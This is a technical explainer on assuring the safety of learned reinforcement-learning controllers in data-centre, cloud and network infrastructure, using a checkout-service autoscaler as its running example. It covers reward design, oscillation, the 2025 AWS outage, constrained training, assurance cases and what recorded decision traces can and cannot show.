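# Safety of Learned Controllers in Critical Computing Infrastructure, and What Recorded Traces Can Show

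## Learned controllers in data centres, clouds and networks

In data centres, cloud platforms and computer networks, programs decide many times a minute, without human supervision, how hard a cooling plant works, how many copies of a web service run, which job gets the next free machine and how fast a computer sends data. Most of these programs follow fixed rules that engineers wrote and still tune by hand. A learned controller does the same work, repeatedly observing a system and acting on it, but it is trained on data to choose its actions. The training usually uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving rewards.

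A trained rule can fit the current workload and act before demand arrives, but a bad rule can overheat equipment or take down a service that millions of people use. Operators therefore want evidence before handing over control. The easiest evidence to get is usually a recorded trace, which is a log of the demands on a system or of what some controller observed and did. Because the new controller did not produce that log, the central question of the subject is how much the log can show about the new controller's safety.

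### The control loop

An online shop's checkout service, for example, may run as several identical copies, called replicas, that share the incoming requests. Every 15 seconds, an autoscaler reads the average utilisation of the replicas' processors and then adds one replica, removes one, or leaves the number unchanged. This loop runs 5,760 times a day, and each reading shows some of the effect of the previous decision.

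The 15-second rhythm is the default in Kubernetes, the most widely deployed system for running such services. Its built-in autoscaler uses a formula, which the documentation page Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* gives as:

desired replicas = current replicas × (current utilisation ÷ target utilisation), rounded up

If ten replicas are running at 90% utilisation and the target is 60%, the formula raises the count to fifteen. The learned autoscaler has no such formula. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (Jay, Rotman and colleagues, 2019) sets out the vocabulary needed to describe what it has instead. The paper's subject is network control, but its terms apply directly to autoscaling.

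The *state* is what the controller observes at each step. Here it is the utilisation and the number of replicas, probably with a few earlier readings. Jay and colleagues trained a network controller on between one and ten past intervals, and found that two intervals eventually worked about as well as ten, but one was too few to learn a comparable rule. An *action* is one of the available choices, and a *reward* is a number that scores what followed. The *policy* maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. At 85% utilisation with ten replicas, it might give probability 0.90 to adding a replica, 0.09 to keeping ten and 0.01 to removing one.

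Training searches for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a new replica takes a minute, or four steps, to become useful. With γ at 0.99, the benefit counts for 96% of its value. With γ at 0.5, it counts for one sixteenth, so training does little to reward planning ahead. Jay and colleagues found the same pattern in their own problem. Training worked quickly with γ at 0.99 and eventually with γ at 0.5, but failed to produce a useful policy with γ at 0.

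Trial and error on a live checkout service would be expensive, so most research systems learn in a *simulator*, a program that imitates the service. The policy then learns nothing about whatever the simulator leaves out. *Offline training* uses a fixed log of past decisions and their results, without new trials, so the policy can learn only from what earlier controllers tried. Some papers use "offline" more loosely, for any training away from the live system. SIGOPS's *LDOS*, an article about a project to build an operating system around learned policies, uses it in this wider sense, which includes training on synthetic data. Some controllers also keep learning while in service, so the policy in use is no longer exactly the one the operator tested.

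### The systems that researchers study

A few research systems recur often. DeepRM (2016) decides which waiting jobs get a cluster's processors and memory. Decima (2019) schedules data-processing jobs made of many dependent stages, choosing which stage runs next and how many workers it gets. Rossi, an autoscaler known by the name of its 2019 paper's first author, changes both the number of a service's containers (the packages in which cloud software runs) and the size of each. Aurora, built by Jay and colleagues, controls congestion by raising or lowering a computer's sending rate to fill a network link without overloading it. Pensieve (2017) picks the bitrate, and so the picture quality, for the next few seconds of a video stream.

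Much of the detailed safety evidence concerns the last two because networking code and data are public. Jay and colleagues released Aurora's training simulator with a test suite, so anyone can retrain the controller or try to break it. Data-centre control has been much more closed. According to Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, shared benchmarks arrived only in 2024 and 2025, and researchers had evaluated nearly all earlier work on private set-ups that others cannot reproduce. This skews the evidence towards networking. A testing method that finds faults in Pensieve has been shown to work on a task where an error gives a viewer a blurry picture, and applying that result to a cooling plant requires further argument.

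### What runs in production

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) write in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* that reinforcement learning is "not used in production at scale" for running cloud services. Control there is reactive and hand-tuned. *SAIR* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which itself proposes a learned autoscaler, also calls the Kubernetes autoscaling rule the production default. SIGOPS notes that the Linux operating system still defaults to CUBIC, a hand-written congestion-control rule it adopted twenty years ago.

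Google's Autopilot, as Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Autopilot*, does not use deep reinforcement learning, although Su and colleagues list it among controllers that do. It sets processor and memory limits for Google's internal jobs, and at the time of the paper, the jobs under its control accounted for over 48% of the company's fleet-wide resource usage. One version takes statistics over a moving window of past usage and adds a safety margin. The machine-learning version runs many simple variants of this idea side by side, each with its own margin and its own rate of forgetting past usage. It picks the variant that would have produced the lowest weighted sum, over the job's own history, of time spent over the limit, time spent under it, and changes to it.

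Autopilot borrows ideas from reinforcement learning, but a reinforcement learner observes only the results of the action it took. Autopilot can use a job's usage over the last period to compute how every possible limit would have performed, because usage mostly does not depend on the limit. Rzadca and colleagues say this makes their problem "considerably easier", and it also lets them tune the system's weights on saved traces. They acknowledge that a job that runs out of memory dies, and that its later load may then rise or fall in ways the saved trace does not contain. They accept this because such events are rare and because they monitor the live system. The checkout autoscaler does not have the same advantage, because removing a replica changes the utilisation of all the others. A log recorded with ten replicas therefore does not show what would have happened with nine.

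Some learned controllers have been deployed, however. *Meta Reinforcement Learning Framework for Predictive Autoscaling in Cloud Environments* describes a capacity system at the Chinese payments company Ant Group that combines traffic forecasts and scaling decisions in one reinforcement-learning pipeline. More often, the learner handles only a small part of the task, a pattern that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds across the production systems it covers. In Meta's advertising system, for instance, reinforcement learning tunes the parameters of an existing bidding controller, which then runs in production without the neural networks used in training. *Learning to Score* (2026) similarly adjusts the weights that an existing cluster scheduler uses to score its options, and cites the safety of end-to-end agents in production as a consideration.

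Both the survey and Ullah and colleagues point to cooling as the area with the best production record. Ullah and colleagues sorted 28 studies of data-centre control using AI of any kind by where each method had been tested. Eighteen had used only simulation or replayed traces. Five had reached real equipment, three of them in a production facility, and nearly all the production evidence concerned cooling. One person did the sorting, from abstracts, and Ullah and colleagues put the simulation-only share between 46% and 82%, so the finding that simulation-only studies outnumber those on real equipment is more reliable than the exact share. Companies also publish less than universities do, and a count of papers misses their unpublished work.

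The gap in cloud services may exist partly because there is little to gain where learning is easiest. Khilji and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning has its most credible results in load balancing and simple scaling, where ordinary rules already do well. The table below shows how they grade the tasks. A service-level objective, in the last row, is a stated target for a service, such as the share of requests it must answer within a time limit.

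| Task | Delay before the effect shows | Reversibility | Risk of a wrong action | Production status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling a service | Seconds to minutes | Partial | Medium | Rules with some machine learning (Autopilot) |
| Load balancing and routing | Seconds | High | Low | Hand-written rules |
| Resource allocation | Seconds to minutes | Partial | High | Reinforcement learning in simulation only |
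| Placing and moving services | Minutes to hours | Low | High | Hand-written rules |
| Control by service-level objective | Variable | Very low | Very high | Largely unexplored |

### How the autoscaler can fail

Suppose the shop's engineers write a reward that subtracts 1 point per replica at each step, plus 10 points at any step in which checkout is too slow. On a busy afternoon the service needs fifteen replicas to be fast enough, so the penalty is 15 points a step. With one replica, the fewest the autoscaler may run, checkout is always too slow, but the penalty is only 11. If training succeeds in maximising this reward, the policy will shrink the service to one replica and leave it there all afternoon.

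Real rewards have the same structure, but their trade-offs are less obvious. *Learning to Remember* (2026) trains an autoscaler on a weighted sum in which the service-level objective has a weight of 0.55, set by repeated hand-tuning. Varying that weight moved the agent's average reward by 0.449, while varying the weight on stability moved it by only 0.055, so the score depends little on whether the controller holds still. In Rossi's published reward, meeting the service target has a weight of 0.90 and changes to the configuration have 0.01. Khilji and colleagues counted roughly 1,500 reconfigurations per test window with this reward, against 56 for a simple threshold rule. They think it is a mistake in principle to make a service-level objective one term among several, because it is a condition the system must meet and no saving in electricity should justify breaching it. That seems right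 for hard limits such as a maximum temperature. For a target that itself permits some slow requests, a weighted term is more reasonable, provided that somebody checks the trade-offs the controller makes.

Aurora shows how fixed reward weights can imply a different trade-off between throughput and delay on a faster link. Its reward is 10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss, with throughput in packets per second and latency in seconds, so an extra 100 packets a second offsets a full second of delay. That was a large share of capacity on the slow links used in training, but it is only about 1% on a link of 128 megabits per second with ordinary 1,500-byte packets.

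*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. For example, the shop runs its first big sale, or a software update doubles the processor time that each request needs, and the same utilisation reading now calls for a different response. Such changes are not always harmful. Jay and colleagues trained Aurora on links of 1.2 to 6 megabits per second, and it worked well at up to 128. Yet it did poorly on links with a delay of 1 millisecond, because the test environment processed real packets, which added about a millisecond of noise absent from the training simulator. The training ranges alone would not have revealed that the second case was the dangerous one. Su and colleagues saw a more obvious failure when they trained two learned autoscalers to convergence in a simulator and moved them to real hardware, where the policies stopped adapting to load.

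Telemetry, the measurements a controller reads, can be late or noisy, and delay alone can make the autoscaler oscillate. Suppose it has learned to add a replica above 65% utilisation and remove one below 55%. It is running ten replicas at 60% when demand rises by half, pushing utilisation to 90%. With fresh readings, it adds one replica per step and settles at fourteen within a minute. If every reading is instead one minute old, it does nothing for the first minute, then keeps adding replicas after there are enough, because the readings still show the shortage. It reaches eighteen replicas, which leaves utilisation too low, so it starts removing them, again continues for too long, and drops to twelve. It then swings between twelve and eighteen every four and a half minutes for as long as demand stays constant.

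Operators call this thrashing or flapping. Khilji and colleagues saw an undamped threshold autoscaler thrash when its readings were ten seconds old, so the problem also occurs without learning. But a policy trained in a simulator with instant readings may well learn the same rule, because that rule works in the simulator. The reward can also cause swings. Su and colleagues warn that a policy trained on threshold-based rewards learns to act only after a violation and then to alternate between too much and too little capacity.

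Engineers have spent years adding safeguards against this to hand-written autoscalers. Kubernetes ignores deviations of less than 10% from the target, and before removing replicas it takes the highest of its own recommendations from the past five minutes. Adding that five-minute rule to the example stops the swing. The count falls gradually from eighteen to sixteen over about ten minutes and stays there, which leaves a spare replica or two. When some replicas report no data, Kubernetes assumes values that make the change smaller. Rzadca and colleagues report much longer delays at Google, where about 40% of jobs that scale by replica count wait two days before scaling down and another 35% wait three. A learned policy has none of these safeguards unless its training rewarded that behaviour or somebody builds them in around it.

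Other controllers also act on the same service. Kubernetes measures utilisation as a share of the processor time that each replica has requested. If an autoscaler that resizes replicas raises each request from 1 core to 1.5, utilisation falls from 60% to 40% with no change in demand. The autoscaler that sets the number of replicas then starts to remove some, although both have followed their rules correctly. SIGOPS describes a Linux case in which one memory policy merges duplicate pages without regard to where another policy has chosen to place them, and performance drops. In the machine-learning services that Su and colleagues studied, adding capacity at the first stage could cause a bottleneck at the graphics processors one or two decision intervals later. This problem is central to congestion control, because senders share a link without knowing of one another. Jay and colleagues left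 fairness between senders as an open question.

### How one decision spreads

An autoscaler that misjudges a single checkout service does limited damage. But operators standardise, and if the same policy controls a thousand services, the same unusual reading can cause the same mistake in all of them at once. The services also depend on each other, and automation of any kind can spread a fault from one to another.

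The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 19 and 20 October 2025 is the best-documented recent case. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) reports that it lasted over 15 hours and affected services including Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat. The automation at fault was ordinary programmed software, not a learned controller. It managed DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to a race condition, a bug that appears only when processes run in a particular order.

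Many other AWS services rely on the DynamoDB database. A program called the Planner regularly wrote a plan listing which machines should answer requests to the database, and three copies of a second program, the Enactor, independently put the plans into effect. Each Enactor checked only once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the one in force. That night one Enactor was badly delayed. By the time it reached the database's main address, a second Enactor had applied a much newer plan, so the first one's check was out of date. The delayed Enactor overwrote the newer plan with its old one, which the second Enactor's clean-up routine then deleted as obsolete. The deletion emptied the address record and left the system in a state that the automation could not repair. Engineers restored the record by hand, and the addresses were back by 2:25 in the morning, a little over two and a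 half hours after the outage began.

The longer part of the outage came afterwards. The system that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one and needs DynamoDB to renew it, so the leases had gradually expired while the database was down. When the database returned, the system began renewing them all, but the work took so long that renewals expired before they finished, and the retries lengthened the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers had to restrict incoming work and restart machines selectively. Once new virtual servers could start again, their network settings arrived late. Load-balancer health checks alternated between failing and passing on working equipment, and the automation repeatedly took it out of service and put it back. This overloaded the health-check system, which triggered automatic failover and removed still more working capacity.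 At 9:36 engineers switched the failover off, and the connection errors cleared.

This case involved late information, oscillation and interaction between controllers, but no machine learning. Khilji and colleagues grade routing decisions as highly reversible and low in risk, which looks optimistic here because the constant reversing was part of the damage. The engineers did, however, have a program they could read. They identified the database's DNS state as the source within 50 minutes, and AWS could later reconstruct, step by step, the order of events that caused the failure. If the Planner had been a neural network, they would have had its recorded inputs and outputs but no written rule to compare them with.

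AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the race condition. For the load balancers, it chose to limit how much capacity a single one can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. The limit holds even when the health checks are wrong, and it would work the same way if a learned policy decided to remove capacity.

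## Safety requirements and the argument that a controller meets them

AWS limits how much capacity a load balancer may remove. An engineer can check this safety requirement by seeing whether the load balancer stayed within the limit in a given hour. A requirement like "the autoscaler must be safe" has to be split into several requirements before it can be checked this way, because the autoscaler fully controls some of the things that matter for safety and only influences others.

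### Five requirements for the autoscaler

The simplest kind of safety requirement limits the controller's own actions. For the checkout service, it could be that the autoscaler never removes more than two replicas in any 60 seconds. Demand and hardware faults cannot force a breach, so a few lines of ordinary code between the policy and the service can enforce it. Kubernetes has settings for such limits, but by default its autoscaler may remove every replica above the configured minimum within 15 seconds. If an operator sets two limits, such as four replicas a minute and 10% a minute, Kubernetes applies the looser one by default, so a service with 80 replicas can lose eight in the first minute.

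A limit on the system's state needs a condition: *average utilisation never stays above 90% for more than two minutes, provided that demand rises by no more than half in any ten minutes.* Utilisation depends on the shoppers as well as the autoscaler, and no autoscaler can keep it down through an unlimited surge. In a cooling plant, the state would be a temperature, and engineers may have to question plant managers who have never written the limits down.

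A service-level objective (SLO) permits some failures. *Distributed Intelligence in the Computing Continuum with Active Inference* (Casamayor Pujol, Sedlak and colleagues, 2025) defines its fulfilment as good events divided by valid events over a set period. The objective for checkout is that, over any four weeks, at least 99.9% of requests succeed within one second. Google's guide *Implementing SLOs* calls the permitted failures an error budget. With 3 million requests in four weeks, the budget is 3,000 failures. Scattered slow requests can use it up, and so can a complete outage of about 40 minutes at the average request rate. The guide recommends several thresholds for response times, such as 90% of requests within 100 milliseconds and 99% within 400, because a single threshold can miss a minority of very slow requests.

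An autoscaler can meet that objective while swinging between twelve and eighteen replicas all day, as the one with minute-old readings did. A stability requirement rules this out: *while demand stays within 5% of a constant level, the replica count changes direction at most twice in any 30 minutes.* The swinging autoscaler would change direction about thirteen times in that time.

The last requirement is that the service recovers after demand has risen faster than the utilisation limit assumes, since the limit no longer applies in that case. Overload can outlast its cause, which Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) call a metastable failure. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, they simulated a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Its clients wait nine seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. They raised the load to 20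 requests a second for 200 seconds, then returned it to normal. Six hundred seconds later the queue was still full. With about 90 requests waiting, each new one waits longer than nine seconds, so the client sends it again and the server spends its time on requests that have already timed out. AWS's server leases behaved in much the same way after the database returned.

In the standard queueing model without retries, a full queue empties in time proportional to its length. An autoscaler trained and tested in such a simulator will therefore never encounter the problem. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) describes the usual classification, in which the trigger can be either extra load or lost capacity. A recovery requirement should cover both: *within ten minutes of the end of a demand spike or the return of failed machines, utilisation is below 90% and 99% of new requests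 succeed within one second.* The autoscaler may not be able to meet this requirement alone. In the simulation, the queue drained quickly when the researchers cut arrivals to 8 requests a second, but an autoscaler cannot control arrivals.

### Why a bound on the average is not enough

Researchers usually bring safety into training through a constrained Markov decision process, which gives each step a cost as well as a reward. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, state the problem for an episode, meaning one complete run of the task:

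maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here E is the expected value (the average over many episodes under the same policy), c is the cost at each step, and d is the budget. For the autoscaler, an episode could be one day, with a budget of 25 and a cost of 1 for every 15-second step in which checkout is too slow.

Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within the budget. For the shop, this policy would mean 25 minutes of slow checkout on one day in ten. A single day with 2,500 slow steps, which is more than ten hours, would also satisfy the constraint if the other 99 days had none. *SteinGate* (2026) also objects that limits on expected cost allow enough safe runs to offset a rare catastrophe.

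A common training method penalizes safety violations, raising the penalty's weight while the average violation exceeds a set limit and lowering it otherwise. It adjusts the weight in the same way for two policies with the same average, even if one has a small violation every day and the other has a severe one once a year. With neural networks, the method does not guarantee that even the average stays within the limit.

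A stricter constraint uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst share of episodes. For the worst 10%, CVaR is 100 with the ten bad days and 250 with the ten-hour day, both far over budget. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) trains a robot under a CVaR limit. Tetteh and Fleming write the worst tenth as 0.1 and the robot paper writes it as 0.9, so a written requirement should spell out the share. Because CVaR is still an average, one day with 250 slow steps, about an hour, would pass alongside 99 perfect days.

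Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks and found that costs in the worst tenth of episodes were 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of those policies also exceeded the budget on average, so the figures partly reflect failed training. On another navigation task, however, one method had an average cost of 20, within the budget of 25, but a cost of 204 in the worst tenth. Tightening the constraint did not help on the dense-hazard tasks they tried, because the policies stopped earning reward before the worst tenth came within budget. On simulated running tasks, several methods kept the worst tenth within budget and still earned reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this depends on how common it is for an episode to be both safe and rewarding. That may favour an autoscaler, since most days at a shop are ordinary, but they did not test anything like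 one. Each of their figures for the worst tenth also rests on only ten of 100 runs, and a trace of 100 days would have the same limitation.

### Invariant or reward term

Khilji and colleagues object to weighting a service-level objective, which they treat as an invariant, a condition that the system must maintain. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give a fuller argument that applies to deep learning in general. They start from the fact that a weight sets the rate at which one objective is traded against another but does not fix the level that results.

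The shop's reward, under which one replica scored better than the necessary fifteen, shows the difficulty. Raising the penalty for a slow step from 10 points to 13 does not change the best choice. Raising it to 15 makes fifteen replicas the best choice. But on a sale day that needs twenty, one replica again scores better with that penalty, losing 16 points instead of 20.

Ramirez and colleagues prove that in some problems no fixed penalty weight gives the solution to the constrained problem. One example is minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The solution is x = π/6. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising cos x + c sin x, where c is the weight. For c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit, and for c above 1 it is at 0, which satisfies the limit but makes cos x larger than necessary, so no value of c gives π/6. In a separate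 experiment, they required a classifier's average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights came within a percentage point of 70%, although a finer search might have found one that did. A method that adjusts the weight during training succeeded at 15 of 20 settings.

The argument about accountability matters most to an auditor. Lowering a weight in a reward formula relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas anyone who reads the specification can see a change from 99.9% to 99.5%. A reward formula can also contain limits that are easy to miss. In *Learning to Remember*, the autoscaler gets the full score for response times up to 20 milliseconds, a lower score up to 50, and a penalty beyond that. The penalty stops growing at −1, so once it reaches that limit, a slow service and a nearly unusable one score the same on response time.

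There is also a good case for weights. Ramirez and colleagues accept them for preferences and for quantities without a clear threshold, and they concede that constrained training can oscillate and that a constraint satisfied in training may fail on new data. Google goes further and treats 100% reliability as the wrong target, because each extra nine costs more and benefits users less, and because a service can never change if it is never allowed to fail. Its teams use the error budget to trade off new features against reliability work. Even Casamayor Pujol and colleagues, whom Khilji and colleagues cite for their objection, treat fulfilment as a fraction to optimise. Their controllers reached a little over 90% with models tested in advance, whereas an invariant must always hold.

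Much of the disagreement goes away if the condition includes the allowance. One slow request is then acceptable, but falling below 99.9% over four weeks is a breach, so the 99.9% belongs among the constraints. Designers can combine electricity use and small differences in speed below the one-second threshold in a weighted reward. The limits on removing replicas and on utilisation need to be enforced outside the reward because, as Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) write in *Assured Autonomy*, "soft penalties are not hard feasibility". Khilji and colleagues want violations, reconfigurations, overload and the slowest response times reported separately, whichever reward the designers choose. When they raised the weight on reconfigurations in Rossi's score from 0.01 to 0.30, a simple threshold rule's lead over the learned policy grew from 99 cost units to 487.

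### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) sets out the top levels of an assurance case for reinforcement learning. The main claim is that the system is acceptably safe, and anyone making it first has to define "acceptably safe", the system and its environment. For the shop, this includes deciding whose risk counts, since shoppers and the other teams sharing the machines have different things to lose.

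Four claims support the main one: the current configuration is safe; when the system learns, it changes only to another safe configuration; if it cannot do so, it can move safely into a fail-safe state; and that state is itself safe. If the shop freezes its policy after training, the claim about learning covers only the updates that engineers install, but a policy that keeps learning in service needs evidence for every change. The fail-safe state is harder to define for the autoscaler than for a vehicle, which can often stop. Holding the replica count constant is dangerous while demand is rising, so the autoscaler's fail-safe state has to be another working controller, such as the Kubernetes formula.

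Bragg and Habli leave the evidence for these claims to later work. They warn that excessive constraints can make a system less safe. For example, a limit on *adding* replicas would slow recovery from a spike. They also call for leading indicators, or warning signs before an accident. For the autoscaler, these could be a rising number of reversals or a shrinking margin below 90% utilisation. Dai and colleagues, who write about generative AI in operations, would give a system more autonomy only when each part of its assurance has a measurable signal, a planned response and a named owner.

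### AMLAS-RL and the delivery vehicle

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building safety arguments for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. Each of its six stages produces part of the argument, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage if a requirement is not met.

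1. *Safety scoping.* The team describes the system and its surroundings, and assigns safety requirements to the learned component. Nothing changes here from AMLAS.
2. *Safety requirements.* Engineers translate the requirements into terms they can build to. For an object detector, that could be a maximum rate of missed objects. In reinforcement learning it is hard to label a single action safe or unsafe, so the requirements concern sequences of steps and overlap with those of the whole system.
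3. *Data management.* A supervised project checks its datasets for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. A reinforcement learner generates its data by acting, so the team applies the same four tests to the simulator. It then writes plans for training, internal testing and verification, and the developers do not see the verification plan.
4. *Model learning.* The developers design the reward, train one or more policies, test them and keep a log of their choices.
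5. *Verification.* An independent team carries out its plan, which should include situations likely to cause trouble and, where possible, formal methods.
6. *Deployment.* Engineers test the policy inside the full system and log erroneous behaviour as sequences, because a single state may not explain a failure.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out. It has to avoid one obstacle and limit its time in eight unsafe zones. In the developers' 1,000 trials, the policy appeared to meet all three requirements, reaching the goal 60.2% of the time against a required 60%. The verification team then obtained these results:

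| Measure | Requirement | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average | 17.52 on average |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle failed two of its requirements when it started near the obstacle, and Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage. The independent plan exposed this weakness, which the developers' random trials had not.

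The passes are less convincing. The limit of 20 time steps applies to each mission, but the tests compare it with an average, and many missions could exceed 20 steps even when the average is 15.51. With 1,000 trials, chance can move a success rate near 60% by about three percentage points either way, so a result of 60.2% does not establish that the true rate is at least 60%. Likewise, 57.6% of 250 trials is weak evidence that the true rate is below 60%. The model checking adds little independent support, because the team estimated the model's probabilities from 5,000 more trials of the same policy in the same simulator. The printed formulas also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so the first formula, as written, requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported figures follow the intended meaning, but the error shows why someone should check that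 a formula matches its requirement before anyone relies on the proof.

In a data centre, the third stage would change most. Imrie and colleagues assume that their simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. A checkout simulator has no retries, late readings or competing controllers unless somebody adds them, so the team would need separate evidence, probably from recorded traces, that the simulator matches the live service. The vehicle's missions also end, and their layouts come from a known random process, whereas checkout runs continuously and nobody knows the distribution of next year's demand. The team must therefore choose a time window and justify which sales, faults and software updates it includes.

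The scoping stage would have to cover the other controllers that act on the service and any legal duties of the operator. Verification trials would start the autoscaler with too few replicas, minute-old readings and a queue already full of retries, which is the equivalent of starting near the obstacle. Confirming a target of 99.9% would take far more trials than confirming one of 60%.

### Evidence for each requirement

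An operator can draw on five kinds of evidence that a controller meets its safety requirements. A recorded trace shows what happened under an earlier controller, and a stress test runs the new controller under difficult conditions, usually simulated ones. A proof shows that a requirement holds for every input in a stated range. A runtime monitor checks a requirement while the controller is running, and a live trial lets the controller run part of the real service.

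| Requirement | Most suitable evidence | What a recorded trace can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Action limit: remove at most two replicas in 60 seconds | Proof that the limiting code cannot exceed this, with a runtime monitor to confirm that the code is active | Any past breach, if the trace includes the controller's decisions |
| State limit: at most two minutes above 90% utilisation, within the stated growth in demand | Stress tests at the edge of the demand condition, then a runtime monitor | Realistic demand for the tests, and how often real demand broke the condition |
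| Service-level objective: 99.9% of requests succeed within one second over four weeks | A live trial of at least four weeks, with a runtime monitor of the error budget | Whether the earlier controller met the objective, but not whether the new one would |
| Stability: at most two reversals in 30 minutes of steady demand | Stress tests with late and noisy readings, then a runtime monitor | Signs of an erratic policy, although recorded readings do not respond to its decisions |
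| Recovery: normal service within ten minutes of a spike or fault | Stress tests that include retries, then a live trial with deliberate faults | How past incidents unfolded, if the trace contains any |

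## Recording traces and replaying them

The shop's web servers may record only a *workload trace*, which shows when each request arrived and how much work it took, but not the controller's decisions. A *decision trace* adds what the autoscaler observed every 15 seconds, what it chose, what Kubernetes carried out and what happened next. An engineer can test a new autoscaler with a workload trace, but needs a decision trace to find out whether the old one ever exceeded its limit on removing replicas.

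### What the public traces contain

Google published a month of data from one cluster in 2011, and several hundred researchers have used it. A second release covers eight clusters, with about 96,000 machines in total, for May 2019. *Yet More Google Compute Cluster Trace Data* (Wilkes, 2020) describes the first release as a record of every job submission, scheduling decision and resource usage in the cluster. It therefore includes some decisions, such as where Borg, Google's cluster manager, placed each task, but not the reasons for them. *Borg* (Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues, 2020) lists explaining the scheduler's choices as a problem for future research.

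A missing field can mislead readers of a trace. Several researchers found surprisingly high failure rates in the 2011 data, and one group counted 1.4 to 6.8 times as many unsuccessful endings as in other traces. Tirmazi and colleagues suspect that most of these were routine. Borg automatically kills a job's children when the job ends, but the 2011 trace left out the links between parents and children. In the 2019 trace, which has the links, 87% of jobs with a parent were killed, compared with 41% of jobs without one. The team also checked simple rules, such as that a job must be submitted before it ends, and found occasional violations of most of them.

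The largest recent release comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of records from a cluster with 155,410 graphics processors (GPUs) and 14 million jobs. The trace gives each job's requested resources, waiting and running times, priority and utilisation. No department may request more than its quota, and Alibaba caps the number of ordinary processors a job can request per GPU. The trace therefore cannot show how much departments would have requested under looser limits.

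### The fields of a decision trace

The table shows one record from a decision trace for the checkout autoscaler. The policy requests an eleventh replica, but the configured maximum is ten.

| Field | Example | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation, as the policy received it | 85% utilisation, ten replicas | The difference between a bad decision and a sensible response to a bad reading |
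| Timestamps | Reading taken at 14:04:15, decision made at 14:05:15 | Any sign that the reading was a minute old |
| Action probabilities | Add 0.90, keep 0.09, remove 0.01 | The means to reweight the log and estimate how another policy would perform |
| Action proposed | Add one replica | The policy's own judgement, good or bad |
| Action carried out | Keep ten | The action that the later outcomes belong to |
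| Override | Configured maximum of ten reached | Who or what changed the decision, and how often this happens |
| Policy and configuration version | Policy 41, limits file 7 | The ability to tell one controller's results from another's |
| Later outcomes | 4% of requests slow over the next five minutes | Any evidence of whether the decision worked |

If the log recorded only the action carried out, an investigator would wrongly conclude that the policy had ignored a reading of 85%. An investigator could just as easily make the opposite error and judge a policy harmless when it keeps trying to remove too many replicas, because the log shows only what a limiter allowed.

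Agarwal, Bird and colleagues measured how much such gaps matter in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016). They built a Microsoft service that learned, among other things, which story to put at the top of the MSN news site. They took a day of its logs, damaged part of the data and trained a policy on the damaged part. They then compared the performance they would have predicted for the policy with its performance on the undamaged part. With correct logs, the two agreed within 5%.

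MSN's editors sometimes override the policy by locking a story in place, and a typical system then records the editors' choice next to the probability of the story that the policy had picked. When Agarwal and colleagues introduced this error into 10% of the records, the prediction was off by a factor of 3.0. Deleting readers' demographic details gave a factor of 2.4, and replacing the browsing history in 20% of records with default values, as if another program had changed it since the decision, gave 1.2. The largest error, a factor of 8.7, came from adding a field to the observation that revealed which action the policy had chosen. The team's remedy is to record the observation, the action and its probability at the moment of decision, because the data that the policy consulted may change later. The same mistakes are easy to make in a data centre, but these factors are a poor guide to the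 size of the error there, because the autoscaler's decisions build on each other, whereas one reader's story hardly affects the next reader.

A system should wait a fixed time before matching outcomes to decisions. In the MSN experiment, counting clicks on two popular stories sooner than clicks on the others made the prediction 1.3 times too high, so the service now waits ten minutes before it matches any outcome to a decision. The problem is worse for the autoscaler, because removing a replica saves money at once but the slow checkouts come minutes later. A record that closes after 15 seconds will therefore make removal look good.

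The version field matters most when the policy keeps learning. MSN received a new model every five minutes, and the service recorded which model made each choice and the information needed to repeat the random draw. An auditor can use these records to re-run a decision exactly. Action probabilities are less useful for a deterministic policy like the Kubernetes formula. It always gives the same answer to the same reading, so the chosen action has probability 1, and reweighting the log cannot show what a different action would have done.

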